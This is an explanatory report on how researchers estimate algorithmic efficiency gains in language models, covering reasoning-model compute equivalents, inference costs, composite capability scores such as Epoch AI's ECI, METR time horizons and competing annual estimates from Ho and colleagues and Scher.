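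The model pairs are partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and the Claude comparison relies on Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a reasoning model had a better base model than its supposed predecessor, the method attributes the difference to reasoning. Another error makes the estimated gain too low. Pretraining methods improved from one GPT model to the next, so the fitted curve overstates how much compute alone raised scores and reaches o1's score at too little compute.

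Reasoning helps some tasks far more than others. With 64,000 thinking tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Among the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs for comparison, scores on about 10% essentially did not improve, and scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. Reasoning models did little better at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. On tasks with no improvement, the compute-equivalent gain is 1.

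Ho and Berg suggest that math improved so much because a computer can check the answers, which gives reinforcement learning a clear signal. Later evidence fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three measures weighted towards programming and math, but found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. However, the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a modest acceleration could easily go undetected. Since most benchmark questions have checkable answers, a gain of 10 probably overstates the benefit for work that is harder to grade.

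*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) measured how fast scores rise when loss is held fixed. It covered 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, all with published parameters and known base models. A linear formula predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's composite capability score, from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace did not require a lower loss.

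This half can't all be credited to post-training, because models with equal loss can also score differently due to their pretraining data, and later models may write longer answers. Ivanov measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the choice of dataset hardly affected the result. But a formula with only loss and date as inputs can't separate the effects of better reinforcement learning from those of better data or more inference compute.

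### When a compute equivalent is misleading

The compute equivalent of any gain measured on a benchmark depends partly on how much the score rises with extra pretraining. If the 200-fold increase in compute in the study of step-by-step checking had added 10 points instead of 20, the compute-equivalent gain would have been 69 instead of 8.

This can produce unrealistic figures. Minerva is a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on scientific papers, and it could also answer by majority vote among many attempts. Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to scores against the logarithm of compute and estimated the combined gain from fine-tuning and voting at 6 on GSM8K and 1.2 million on MATH. They consider some of these estimates implausibly high and a sign that a straight line is the wrong fit. Researchers may also report the benchmarks on which their technique does best, so gains taken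 from published papers tend to be too high.

For some tasks, no compute equivalent exists. A language model without tools can't run a program or browse the web, however long its pretraining, so comparing it with an agent that can do these things gives no finite ratio. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent design with another instead. Ho and Berg raise a related problem. When a gain is very large, there may not be enough text for the equivalent pretraining run.

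Larger models benefit more from chain-of-thought prompting and from solved examples in the prompt, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools. A gain measured on a small model could therefore understate the gain for a frontier model. But the large PaLM model had trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and inflated the estimate of 9 for chain-of-thought prompting. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

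Reinforcement learning also uses training compute. If it takes r times as much as pretraining did, the efficiency gain in total training compute is

$$G_{\text{total}} = \frac{G}{1 + r}.$$

Ho and Berg think r was below 0.2 for the models they studied, so a gain of 10 would still be at least 8.3. By July 2025, a chart from xAI suggested that reinforcement learning for its Grok 4 model had taken about as much compute as pretraining. With r near 1, a gain of 10 becomes about 5.

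Toby Ord of Oxford University, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), expects this cost to become prohibitive. On OpenAI's charts for AIME, a difficult math contest, 100 times more inference compute raised scores from about 20% to 80%. Reinforcement learning would have needed about 10,000 times more compute to do the same. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in its compute makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these figures come from very few data points, and that in one smaller study a better reinforcement-learning algorithm more than doubled the slope of the scaling curve. The 10,000-fold figure is best read as a rough description of OpenAI's early methods.

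### Inference compute and the number of answers

*Cerebras-GPT* (2023), a study of open models, compares models by their pretraining compute plus the inference compute for all the tokens developers expect them to process. Inference takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N parameters.

Suppose a reasoning model matches the score of a base model trained with ten times as much compute, but writes thirty times as many tokens per answer (15,000 on average, versus 500). The reasoning model has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took 6ND, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The base model took 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer increased parameters and data by the same factor, so it has 316 billion parameters.

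One answer takes 3.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP from the base model and 3.0 × 10¹⁵ from the reasoning model. The reasoning model starts with a saving of 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP and loses 2.7 × 10¹⁵ of it with each answer:

| Answers produced | Base model, total FLOP | Reasoning model, total FLOP | Overall efficiency gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.20 × 10²⁵ | 1.20 × 10²⁴ | 10 |
| 100 million | 1.20 × 10²⁵ | 1.50 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 |
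| 1 billion | 1.23 × 10²⁵ | 4.20 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 |
| 4 billion | 1.33 × 10²⁵ | 1.32 × 10²⁵ | 1.0 |
| 10 billion | 1.52 × 10²⁵ | 3.12 × 10²⁵ | 0.49 |
| 100 billion | 4.36 × 10²⁵ | 3.01 × 10²⁶ | 0.14 |

The two models break even at about 4 billion answers. A service that produced a billion answers a day would reach that number in four days, but a research group that wanted a few thousand difficult proofs would never reach it. The calculation leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning. If that doubled the reasoning model's training compute, its gain in training compute would fall from a factor of 10 to a factor of 5, but the break-even point would fall only to 3.6 billion answers.

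This example assumes that the two models are equally good at every question, which real models are not. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, gave a smaller PaLM 2 model extra inference compute and compared it with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. They kept the total compute equal and tested both on MATH. If R is the number of tokens in ordinary use divided by the number in pretraining, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by

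$$14 + \frac{3 \times 13}{R}.$$

The multiple is about 258 when R is 0.16, but only 16 when R is 22. Extra inference was generally better on easy and medium questions, or when R was low, while the larger model was often better on hard questions and when R was high. Extra inference helped very little on the hardest questions, so no fixed exchange rate between the two kinds of compute would have been right for the whole benchmark.

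Planning for heavy inference also changes which base model a developer should train. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that, with fixed budgets for training and for repeated attempts at inference, developers should train smaller models on much more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. A model with a tenth of the parameters can make ten times as many attempts on the same inference budget. However, it has a higher loss than a model trained by the rule on the same training budget. Efficiency measured by loss would therefore appear to fall, even though the smaller model is the better choice under these budgets.

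### Algorithmic progress or a shift of spending

A reasoning method counts as algorithmic progress by the usual definition because it reduces the training compute needed for a fixed score. Letting GPT-4o write for longer would not have produced o1's results if GPT-4o couldn't make use of the extra tokens. Ho and Berg therefore call reasoning training a major algorithmic innovation.

The opposing argument is that most of the benefit comes from spending more on each answer. Ho and Berg had attributed the gain in roughly equal parts to reasoning training and to extended thinking. But even with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), corrected for this by estimating what the newer model would score with answers as short as the older one's:

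| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Further points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

These percentages fairly describe where the higher running costs come from. They are less convincing as a way to assign credit, because reinforcement learning taught the model to use the longer answers productively. Without that training, much of the gain in the third column might not have been possible, however much was spent on running the model.

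Extra inference can create an apparent efficiency gain with no improvement in how the model learns. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (2026) stopped training early and made up for it with more inference, such as repeated attempts at each question. This reduced training compute by up to 92% without lowering accuracy, which would look like an efficiency gain of up to 12.5-fold if only training compute were counted.

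*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* avoids the dispute by classing reasoning and reinforcement learning among changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. This is reasonable for tasks that no base model can do, but it seems too strict for GPQA Diamond, where larger base models score higher and it is at least meaningful to compare gains from reasoning with gains from scale.

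A given level of performance becomes cheaper to run after it is first reached, which suggests that reasoning does more than move spending from training to inference. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used only about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, even though much of the progress at the top required more expensive models. Cheaper hardware and competition account for some of this decline, and Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

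The right measure depends on what the estimate is for. Training compute is a reasonable guide to how soon someone could first demonstrate a dangerous capability, because a demonstration needs few answers and, as Davidson and colleagues note, inference for a single use usually takes very little compute. A company deciding how to serve millions of customers needs the total in the worked example, which accounts for the number of tokens per answer.

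## Building one capability score from many benchmarks

Most benchmarks saturate within one to three years, and a training method can help a lot on one benchmark and not at all on another. Composite capability scores are meant to avoid both problems by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI's ECI is one such score, and it uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025).

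### Fitting the scores

Ho and colleagues predict a model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(θ − D)), where θ is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function. The slope reflects how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small rise in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep.

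Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example from the ECI, which uses larger numbers for the same quantities. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model has to gain about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models near 145, while WeirdML can still separate models much further from that level.

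Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. Some scores came from Epoch AI's tests, which use a consistent setup. Others came from outside sources, where the prompt, the software around the model or the inference compute could differ between models. Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer scores.

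The fit starts with all capabilities and difficulties at 0 and all slopes at 1. A standard least-squares program then adjusts them to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty that discourages extreme values. The fit uses no release dates or training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, so Ho and colleagues set them by giving WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A capability of 0 therefore corresponds to a score of 50% on WinoGrande, and a capability of 1 corresponds to 73%. Anchoring the scale to a different benchmark made little difference to the results.

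### How overlap links models

Suppose model A has a score only on an easy benchmark, model C has a score only on a hard one, and model B has scores on both. The easy benchmark is the anchor, with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Assume for now that the hard benchmark also has a slope of 1.

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | not tested | 0 |
| Model B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
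| Model C | not tested | 73% | 4 |

B's capability must be 2, because σ(2) is 0.88. B's 27% on the hard benchmark corresponds to σ(−1), so that benchmark's difficulty is 1 above B's capability, or 3. C's 73% corresponds to σ(1), so C's capability is 4. The fit places C four units above A, although the two were never evaluated on the same benchmark. It also predicts that A would score 5% on the hard benchmark and C would score 98% on the easy one.

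These results depend on the assumed slope. If the hard benchmark has a slope of 2, the same four scores imply a difficulty of 2.5 for that benchmark and a capability of 3 for C. Four scores can't determine all five unknowns, which are the three capabilities and the hard benchmark's difficulty and slope. Testing another model on both benchmarks would add two scores but only one unknown, which would be enough to determine the slope as long as the new model's capability differed from B's.

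The link is also weak if B is near the top or bottom of either curve. If B scored 98% on the easy benchmark, its capability would be 3.9, and at 99% it would be 4.6. That one point would also raise C's capability by 0.7. If B had scored around 50%, one point would have raised C's capability by only 0.04.

Epoch AI published scores for about 130 model versions on the math benchmarks GSM8K, OTIS Mock AIME and FrontierMath. Only five of them have scores on both GSM8K and Mock AIME, and all five got at least 82% on GSM8K and at most 7% on Mock AIME. No model has scores on both GSM8K and FrontierMath. These three benchmarks alone would therefore link the models of early 2023 to those of 2025 only very loosely. The full index has about 40 benchmarks, which provide other links between the same models.

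### What the units mean

Differences in capability between models are easier to interpret than a single value, such as GPT-5's 2.6 or so, because they can be converted to changes in the odds of success. The odds are the score divided by one minus the score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, each additional unit of capability multiplies the odds by 2.7, a step statisticians call one logit. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a computer-science benchmark, uses ten points per logit for its capability index, which is adapted from ECI.

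Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This equal spacing depends on assuming that every benchmark follows a logistic curve, because the scores alone can't determine which scale is right. If one replaced every capability with its exponential and redrew the benchmark curves to match, every predicted score would stay the same, but steps that had been equal would become very unequal.

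Ho and colleagues tested this assumption by replacing the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The line fitted about equally well, with an R² (the share of the variation in scores that the fit accounts for) of 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the sigmoid. But the two shapes can imply very different capability gains for the same change in score. On a sigmoid, going from 90% to 99% takes as much extra capability as going from 23% to 77%, while on a straight line it takes one sixth as much. The difference should be smaller in the full index, since most models have a mid-range score on some benchmark, but it could matter for the best models if they are near the ceiling on most benchmarks.

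The units also don't always match people's impressions. In a version of the fit that included older data, GPT-4 scored about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 scored about 1.0 above GPT-4, yet many people found the second step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change feel gradual. They also warn that the estimates for early models are based on sparse data.

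An uneven scale matters for measuring algorithmic efficiency mainly when an analyst has to convert a difference in capability into compute. Ho and colleagues did this to estimate that efficiency improves roughly sixfold a year.

### Time horizons as a cross-check

Comparing the scale with the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, can give it a more concrete meaning. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR had software engineers and the models attempt the same set of programming-related tasks.

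Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, show how closely this resembles a composite capability score. In one version of the calculation, the probability p that model j completes a task of human length t follows

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_j - \beta \log_2 t.$$

At the time horizon, p is one half and the left side is zero, so the logarithm of the time horizon is a_j/β. This logarithm is also a capability on a logistic scale. METR measures a task's difficulty by the time humans take to complete it, whereas Ho and colleagues estimate difficulty from the AI models' scores.

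Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between the capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both. On the remaining 40%, the line had an R² of 0.85. A similar line based only on GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median R² for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, so the high figure could easily be due to chance.

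The fitted conversion, in minutes, is

$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,\theta - 4.58}.$$

The estimated time horizon doubles with every 0.19-unit increase in capability. For GPT-4, with a capability of 1.60, the estimate is 3.8 minutes, close to the 4 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian quote. For GPT-5 at its high setting, with a capability of 2.65, it is about three hours.

Doubling the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, allowing a more flexible relation between human time and difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increased across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The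 human times are also uncertain, since METR had to use an expert's estimate instead of measured times for 29% of the tasks.

The correlation is good evidence that Epoch AI's benchmarks and METR's tasks rank models similarly. It is weaker evidence that either scale spaces them correctly, because both calculations assume a logistic curve. The models also range from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and almost any broad test would show a large difference between those two.

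*Messier* (2026) fitted a simpler model, in which all slopes are equal, to the results of individual tasks instead of benchmark averages. The resulting scores for 74 AI models had a rank correlation of 0.84 with ECI. The correlation was about the same with versions of ECI that cover only programming or only mathematics.

### Errors in the fit

Ho and colleagues also compared each actual score with the one their model predicted. The mean squared error was 0.0098, so a typical prediction was off by about 10 percentage points. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40.

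Some of the errors show a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests models on images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google DeepMind more on images.

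New benchmarks on which every model does badly are especially hard to fit. If the best model scores 2%, the benchmark's difficulty is 3.9 units above that model with a slope of 1, but only 1.9 units above it with a slope of 2, and scores near zero do little to show which slope is right. Ho and colleagues think their method tends to overestimate the difficulty of such benchmarks, so current models may be closer to doing well on the hardest ones than the estimates imply.

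This affects mainly the benchmark, not the models, since a model's capability score also depends on its results on other benchmarks. Leaving out random subsets of the benchmarks barely changed the overall trend. The median rate of improvement at the frontier was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the full data, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

### ECI, AECI and MCI

Epoch AI updates the ECI as new results come in. The index uses the same equation as the paper, but sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 instead of anchoring the scale to WinoGrande. Those two models are 0.84 units apart in the paper, so one of the paper's units is about 24 ECI points. Doubling the time horizon therefore corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points, close to the rough figure of 5 that Epoch AI gave when it launched the index.

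Epoch AI has also changed its fitting method to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. The model allows for less random variation in scores near 0% and 100% than in the middle. If a benchmark's scores typically vary by 10 points around a prediction of 50%, then under the model they vary by only about 4 points around a prediction of 95%. An error of 5 points therefore gets more weight near 100%, whereas ordinary least squares gives it the same weight everywhere.

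The index draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter it, which excludes models tested only on benchmarks that are far too easy or far too hard for them. The published intervals show uncertainty relative to the two anchor models, which have no intervals of their own. Each update refits everything together, so a model's ECI can change even if the model hasn't been retested. Comparisons should therefore use scores from the same update.

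AECI is Anthropic's internal version of ECI. It uses ECI's method but adds results from Anthropic's own benchmarks, according to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a blog post by a statistical consultant. Anthropic introduced AECI in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. It shared the scores only as a plot, so the consultant had to estimate the values from the image.

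A reference page titled *Epoch AI* reports that AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. The two sets of results overlap little, as in the example of models A and C with very few models like B. AECI and ECI scores are therefore not directly comparable. The internal benchmarks give Anthropic more information about its own models, but outsiders can't check the questions or repeat the fit.

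MCI is METR's composite capability score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update on public models, includes MCI's modelling method. The update is narrower than ECI because it focuses on abilities that could speed up AI research. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), METR added much longer tasks to its evaluations, along with more open-ended ones that require judgment. A model that is unusually good at AI research could therefore look better in METR's results than on ECI's broader mix of benchmarks.

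### Principal components and training compute

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto took a different approach in a 2024 paper on "observational scaling laws", using principal component analysis. Given a table of models' benchmark scores, this method finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, called the first component. The second component is the combination that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. According to Ho and colleagues, a handful of components explained much of the variation in scores, and within some model families these components rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

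This link to compute is useful for forecasting, because a developer can estimate how a larger model in the same family will perform without training it. It is less convenient for measuring algorithmic efficiency, where the goal is to find the relation between compute and capability. Ho and colleagues estimate capability without assuming any such relation, so they can then plot capability against compute and check whether the points follow a line.

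The advantage is only partial, since they assume a linear relationship when they convert capability into an efficiency gain. But anyone who doubts that step can still use the capability scores. Their method also easily handles missing scores, while ordinary principal component analysis needs a complete table. However, using several components can show that models have different strengths, which a single capability score can't do.

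### Can one number represent many abilities?

If capability were really one number, models with the same ECI would get similar scores on every benchmark. Epoch AI's data contains clear exceptions:

| Model | ECI | Benchmark | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 133.6 | OTIS Mock AIME | 9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 134.7 | OTIS Mock AIME | 45% |
| Falcon-180B | 114.0 | GSM8K | 54% |
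| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 113.6 | GSM8K | 84% |

A buyer who wanted a model for contest mathematics would learn very little from the ECI scores of the first two. Epoch AI acknowledges that specialized models can also get a low ECI despite being very good in their own field.

These differences are partly systematic. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's principal component analysis of nearly the same data, in which two components explained most of the variation. The first was roughly general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a pattern common in Claude models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the coding advantage persisted through most generations of Claude. The weakness in mathematics may be fading, since the math scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and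 4.7 were within a point of their general ECI.

Ho and colleagues accept the objection. In a post about the paper, they call the idea of a single number "over-simplified". They argue that it still works well enough to be useful, because the rankings broadly match people's experience of the AI models and the capability score predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. They chose the simplest version because methods for combining benchmarks were largely untested, and they suggest that future work could use several dimensions. Users can also fit the statistical model to a different selection of benchmarks to suit a particular purpose, and Epoch AI now offers separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

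This defense is reasonable when the models are far apart, since a single dimension is enough to show that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4. It is less convincing for close competitors. The ten best models in the paper's data were within about 0.2 units of each other, so differences in specialization could easily determine their ranking.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Because the method uses benchmark averages, splitting one benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would nearly double its influence without changing any questions. Ho and colleagues say their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A training method that improves only mathematics would therefore raise the composite score and the measured efficiency gain more than it would if most of the benchmarks tested writing or image tasks. Abilities that none of the benchmarks test do not affect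 the score. In METR's update, for example, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not find any of the results useful.

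## How much compute the same capability needs in successive model generations

A composite score puts GPT-4 and GPT-5 on one scale, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in their scores came from better methods and how much from more compute. To separate the two, analysts need each model's training compute and an estimate of how much extra compute alone would have raised the score, both of which are uncertain. Estimates of efficiency gains based on composite scores range from under 3 to about 60 times a year, even though most cover the same period.

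### Converting points into compute

Suppose capability rises by k units for each tenfold increase in compute when the methods stay the same, and by g units a year when compute stays the same. A year of better methods is then worth g/k tenfold increases in compute, so the annual efficiency gain is

$$G = 10^{\,g/k}.$$

Nobody can observe g directly, because developers use more compute every year as well as better methods. Analysts can observe the total yearly rise in the best scores, T, and subtract the part that compute explains. If compute grows by c orders of magnitude a year, then g = T − kc, and

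$$\log_{10} G = \frac{T}{k} - c.$$

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues found that the best scores rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval: 0.45 to 0.67). The table assumes that the compute behind those scores grew by 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 4.5.

| k (units per tenfold compute) | Annual gain if T = 0.45 | Annual gain if T = 0.55 | Annual gain if T = 0.67 |
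|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7 | 15 | 38 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3 | 5 |

The result is so sensitive to k because k affects it in two ways. If k is lower, less of the rise in scores is attributed to compute and more to better methods, and each unit of the rise attributed to methods is equivalent to more compute. Overstating the growth of compute by 0.1 orders of magnitude a year lowers the estimated gain by about a fifth, whatever k is.

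The formula also magnifies changes in the pace of capability growth. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the best ECI score accelerated by 90% in April 2024. In the paper's units, Ho and colleagues estimate a rise of 0.35 units a year before the change and 0.69 after it. With k at 0.4 and compute growing by the assumed 0.65 orders of magnitude a year throughout, the annual efficiency gain would have jumped from 1.7-fold to 12-fold. The acceleration may not be real, since the same test also detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated datasets that had none. If it was real, a single rate for 2023 to 2025 is an average of two very different rates.

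### An estimate from three Llama families

To estimate k, Ho and colleagues needed models that differed in compute but not in data or methods. Only three model families had enough results, all from Meta and with four models each. They report k for each 2.7-fold increase in compute (one natural-log unit), which the table converts to tenfold increases.

| Family | k per tenfold compute | Annual efficiency gain | 95% confidence interval |
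|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 5 | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.46 | 4 | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 20 | 7 to 50 |

The average k is 0.387. Ho and colleagues used it to subtract the effect of compute from each model's capability, and called the remainder the model's algorithmic quality. Among the most capable models at each date, this quality rose by 0.297 units a year. The central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 10^(0.297/0.387), or about 6, each year, with a range of 1 to 50 across the three families.

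The top of that range comes from the Llama 3.1 family, and Ho and colleagues can't explain why its k is so low. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, could lower k by making the small models unusually good for their compute. As far as they know, though, Meta did not distill the smaller Llama 3.1 models. They trust this family's result less than the others but had no strong reason to drop it.

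None of the three families consists of reasoning models, but every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Using a Llama slope for o3 assumes that extra pretraining raises a reasoning model's score by as many points as it raises a Llama model's. The actual gain for a reasoning model may be larger or smaller.

Ho and colleagues tried several other versions:

| Change to the method | Annual efficiency gain | Range |
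|---|---|---|
| Include distilled models | 5 | not given |
| Follow the models with the best algorithmic quality | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| Estimate k from all models together | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Fit capability to compute and release date at once | 20 | 7 to 40 |

The third version probably underestimates the efficiency gain. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so a line fitted to all of them attributes some of the effect of better methods to compute. This raises k to 0.51 and lowers the estimated gain. Adding the release date, as in the last version, should help in principle, but compute and release date rise together so closely that the fit can't reliably separate their effects. The last version's figures imply a k of only about 0.28.

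All these versions assume that better methods add the same number of units at every scale, but better methods could instead raise k. Suppose an old and a new recipe are equally good at 10²³ FLOP, but k is 0.4 for the old one and 0.5 for the new one. The old recipe then needs 3.2 times as much compute to match a new model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and 5.6 times as much to match one trained with 10²⁶, so no single number describes the efficiency gain. Ho and colleagues did not have enough frontier models at different scales to test whether better methods raise k.

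### Reaching the same score with less compute

An analyst can avoid k by looking for later models that match an earlier one with less compute. Ho and colleagues did this as a check. They took bands of capability 0.3 units wide and found the first model in each band with known training compute. Among later models in the band, they kept each one that used less compute than any before it, then fitted a line to the falling compute. They required at least three such models.

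In the ten bands with enough data, the compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. The two highest figures, 400 and 300, come from bands that mostly overlap (1.2 to 1.5 and 1.3 to 1.6), so they are closer to one outlier than to two separate ones.

Models in the same band also have only roughly equal capability. With k at 0.4, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to a factor of 5.6 in compute. If the first model is near the top of its band and the later ones are near the bottom, some of the apparent reduction in compute comes from a drop in capability. Narrower bands would reduce this error but would contain too few models.

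Short gaps between releases produce even stranger results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Ho and colleagues point out that a careless analyst could annualize this as an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 240 million times, per year. The fivefold difference reflects differences between the two developers much more than anything learned in that month.

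They also held compute to within a factor of √2 of a reference level and measured how fast capability rose. The median was about 0.4 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 1.6. With their average k, that median is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about 11, close to the median of 10 from the bands. They trust the direct comparisons less than their main estimate of 6 because so few models meet the conditions.

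### Scher's estimate of 16 to 60 times a year

Aaron Scher, a researcher at the AI-risk nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks the direct approach deserves more weight. Ho and colleagues' main estimate depends on a slope from only 12 models, whereas direct comparisons can use many more. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) presents Scher's version of the direct approach for 2023 to 2025.

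Scher combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten widely used benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5, 10, 15 and so on), Scher listed the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The median result across thresholds was a 16-fold reduction in the compute needed each year, which means it halved every 2.9 months. A weighted mean, with weights that Scher chose by judgment, gave a 57-fold reduction (rounded to 60 in the paper's title), or a halving every 2.0 months.

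The estimates vary across thresholds as widely as Ho and colleagues' bands do. At a score of 50, the gain was 2.1× per year, based on two models released five weeks apart. At 45, it was about 30,000× per year. That last estimate has a large effect on the headline figure. Without it, the weighted mean would be about 25× per year.

One critic objected that the results depended heavily on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. Both developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for less efficient methods, so later models could match theirs with less compute without being much more efficient than the best models of the time. The critic expected the estimate to fall to about the level of earlier work if Scher removed the two models, and suggested reporting one rate for catching up with Llama or Grok and another for GPT, Claude or Gemini.

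Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16, and the weighted mean fell only from 57 to 44. At the threshold of 45, where Grok 3 was the first model to qualify, the trend without Grok 3 was still about 3.5 orders of magnitude a year. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong but noted that 57 to 44 is a big change from removing two models.

The critic's broader doubts are harder to answer. Developers of later models have had more time to train for the benchmarks in the index, and some test questions may have leaked into training data. Later models are also more likely to be reasoning models, which replace some training compute with inference compute. Scher compares Qwen2.5-72B with the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later. The newer model did better with roughly a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a reduction of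 about 40-fold per year. But it cost about as much per token and wrote many more tokens, so each answer cost more.

Scher replies that inference usually costs little compared with the budget of someone planning serious harm, so whether a model can do a task at all matters more than how much it costs to run.

Scher and the critic ended up with similar forecasts. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp reached a score of 65 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher forecast that the least compute needed to reach that score a year later would be 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a 20-fold reduction, while the critic forecast 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a 13-fold reduction. Scher's overall estimate, which took other evidence into account, was also a 20-fold reduction per year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

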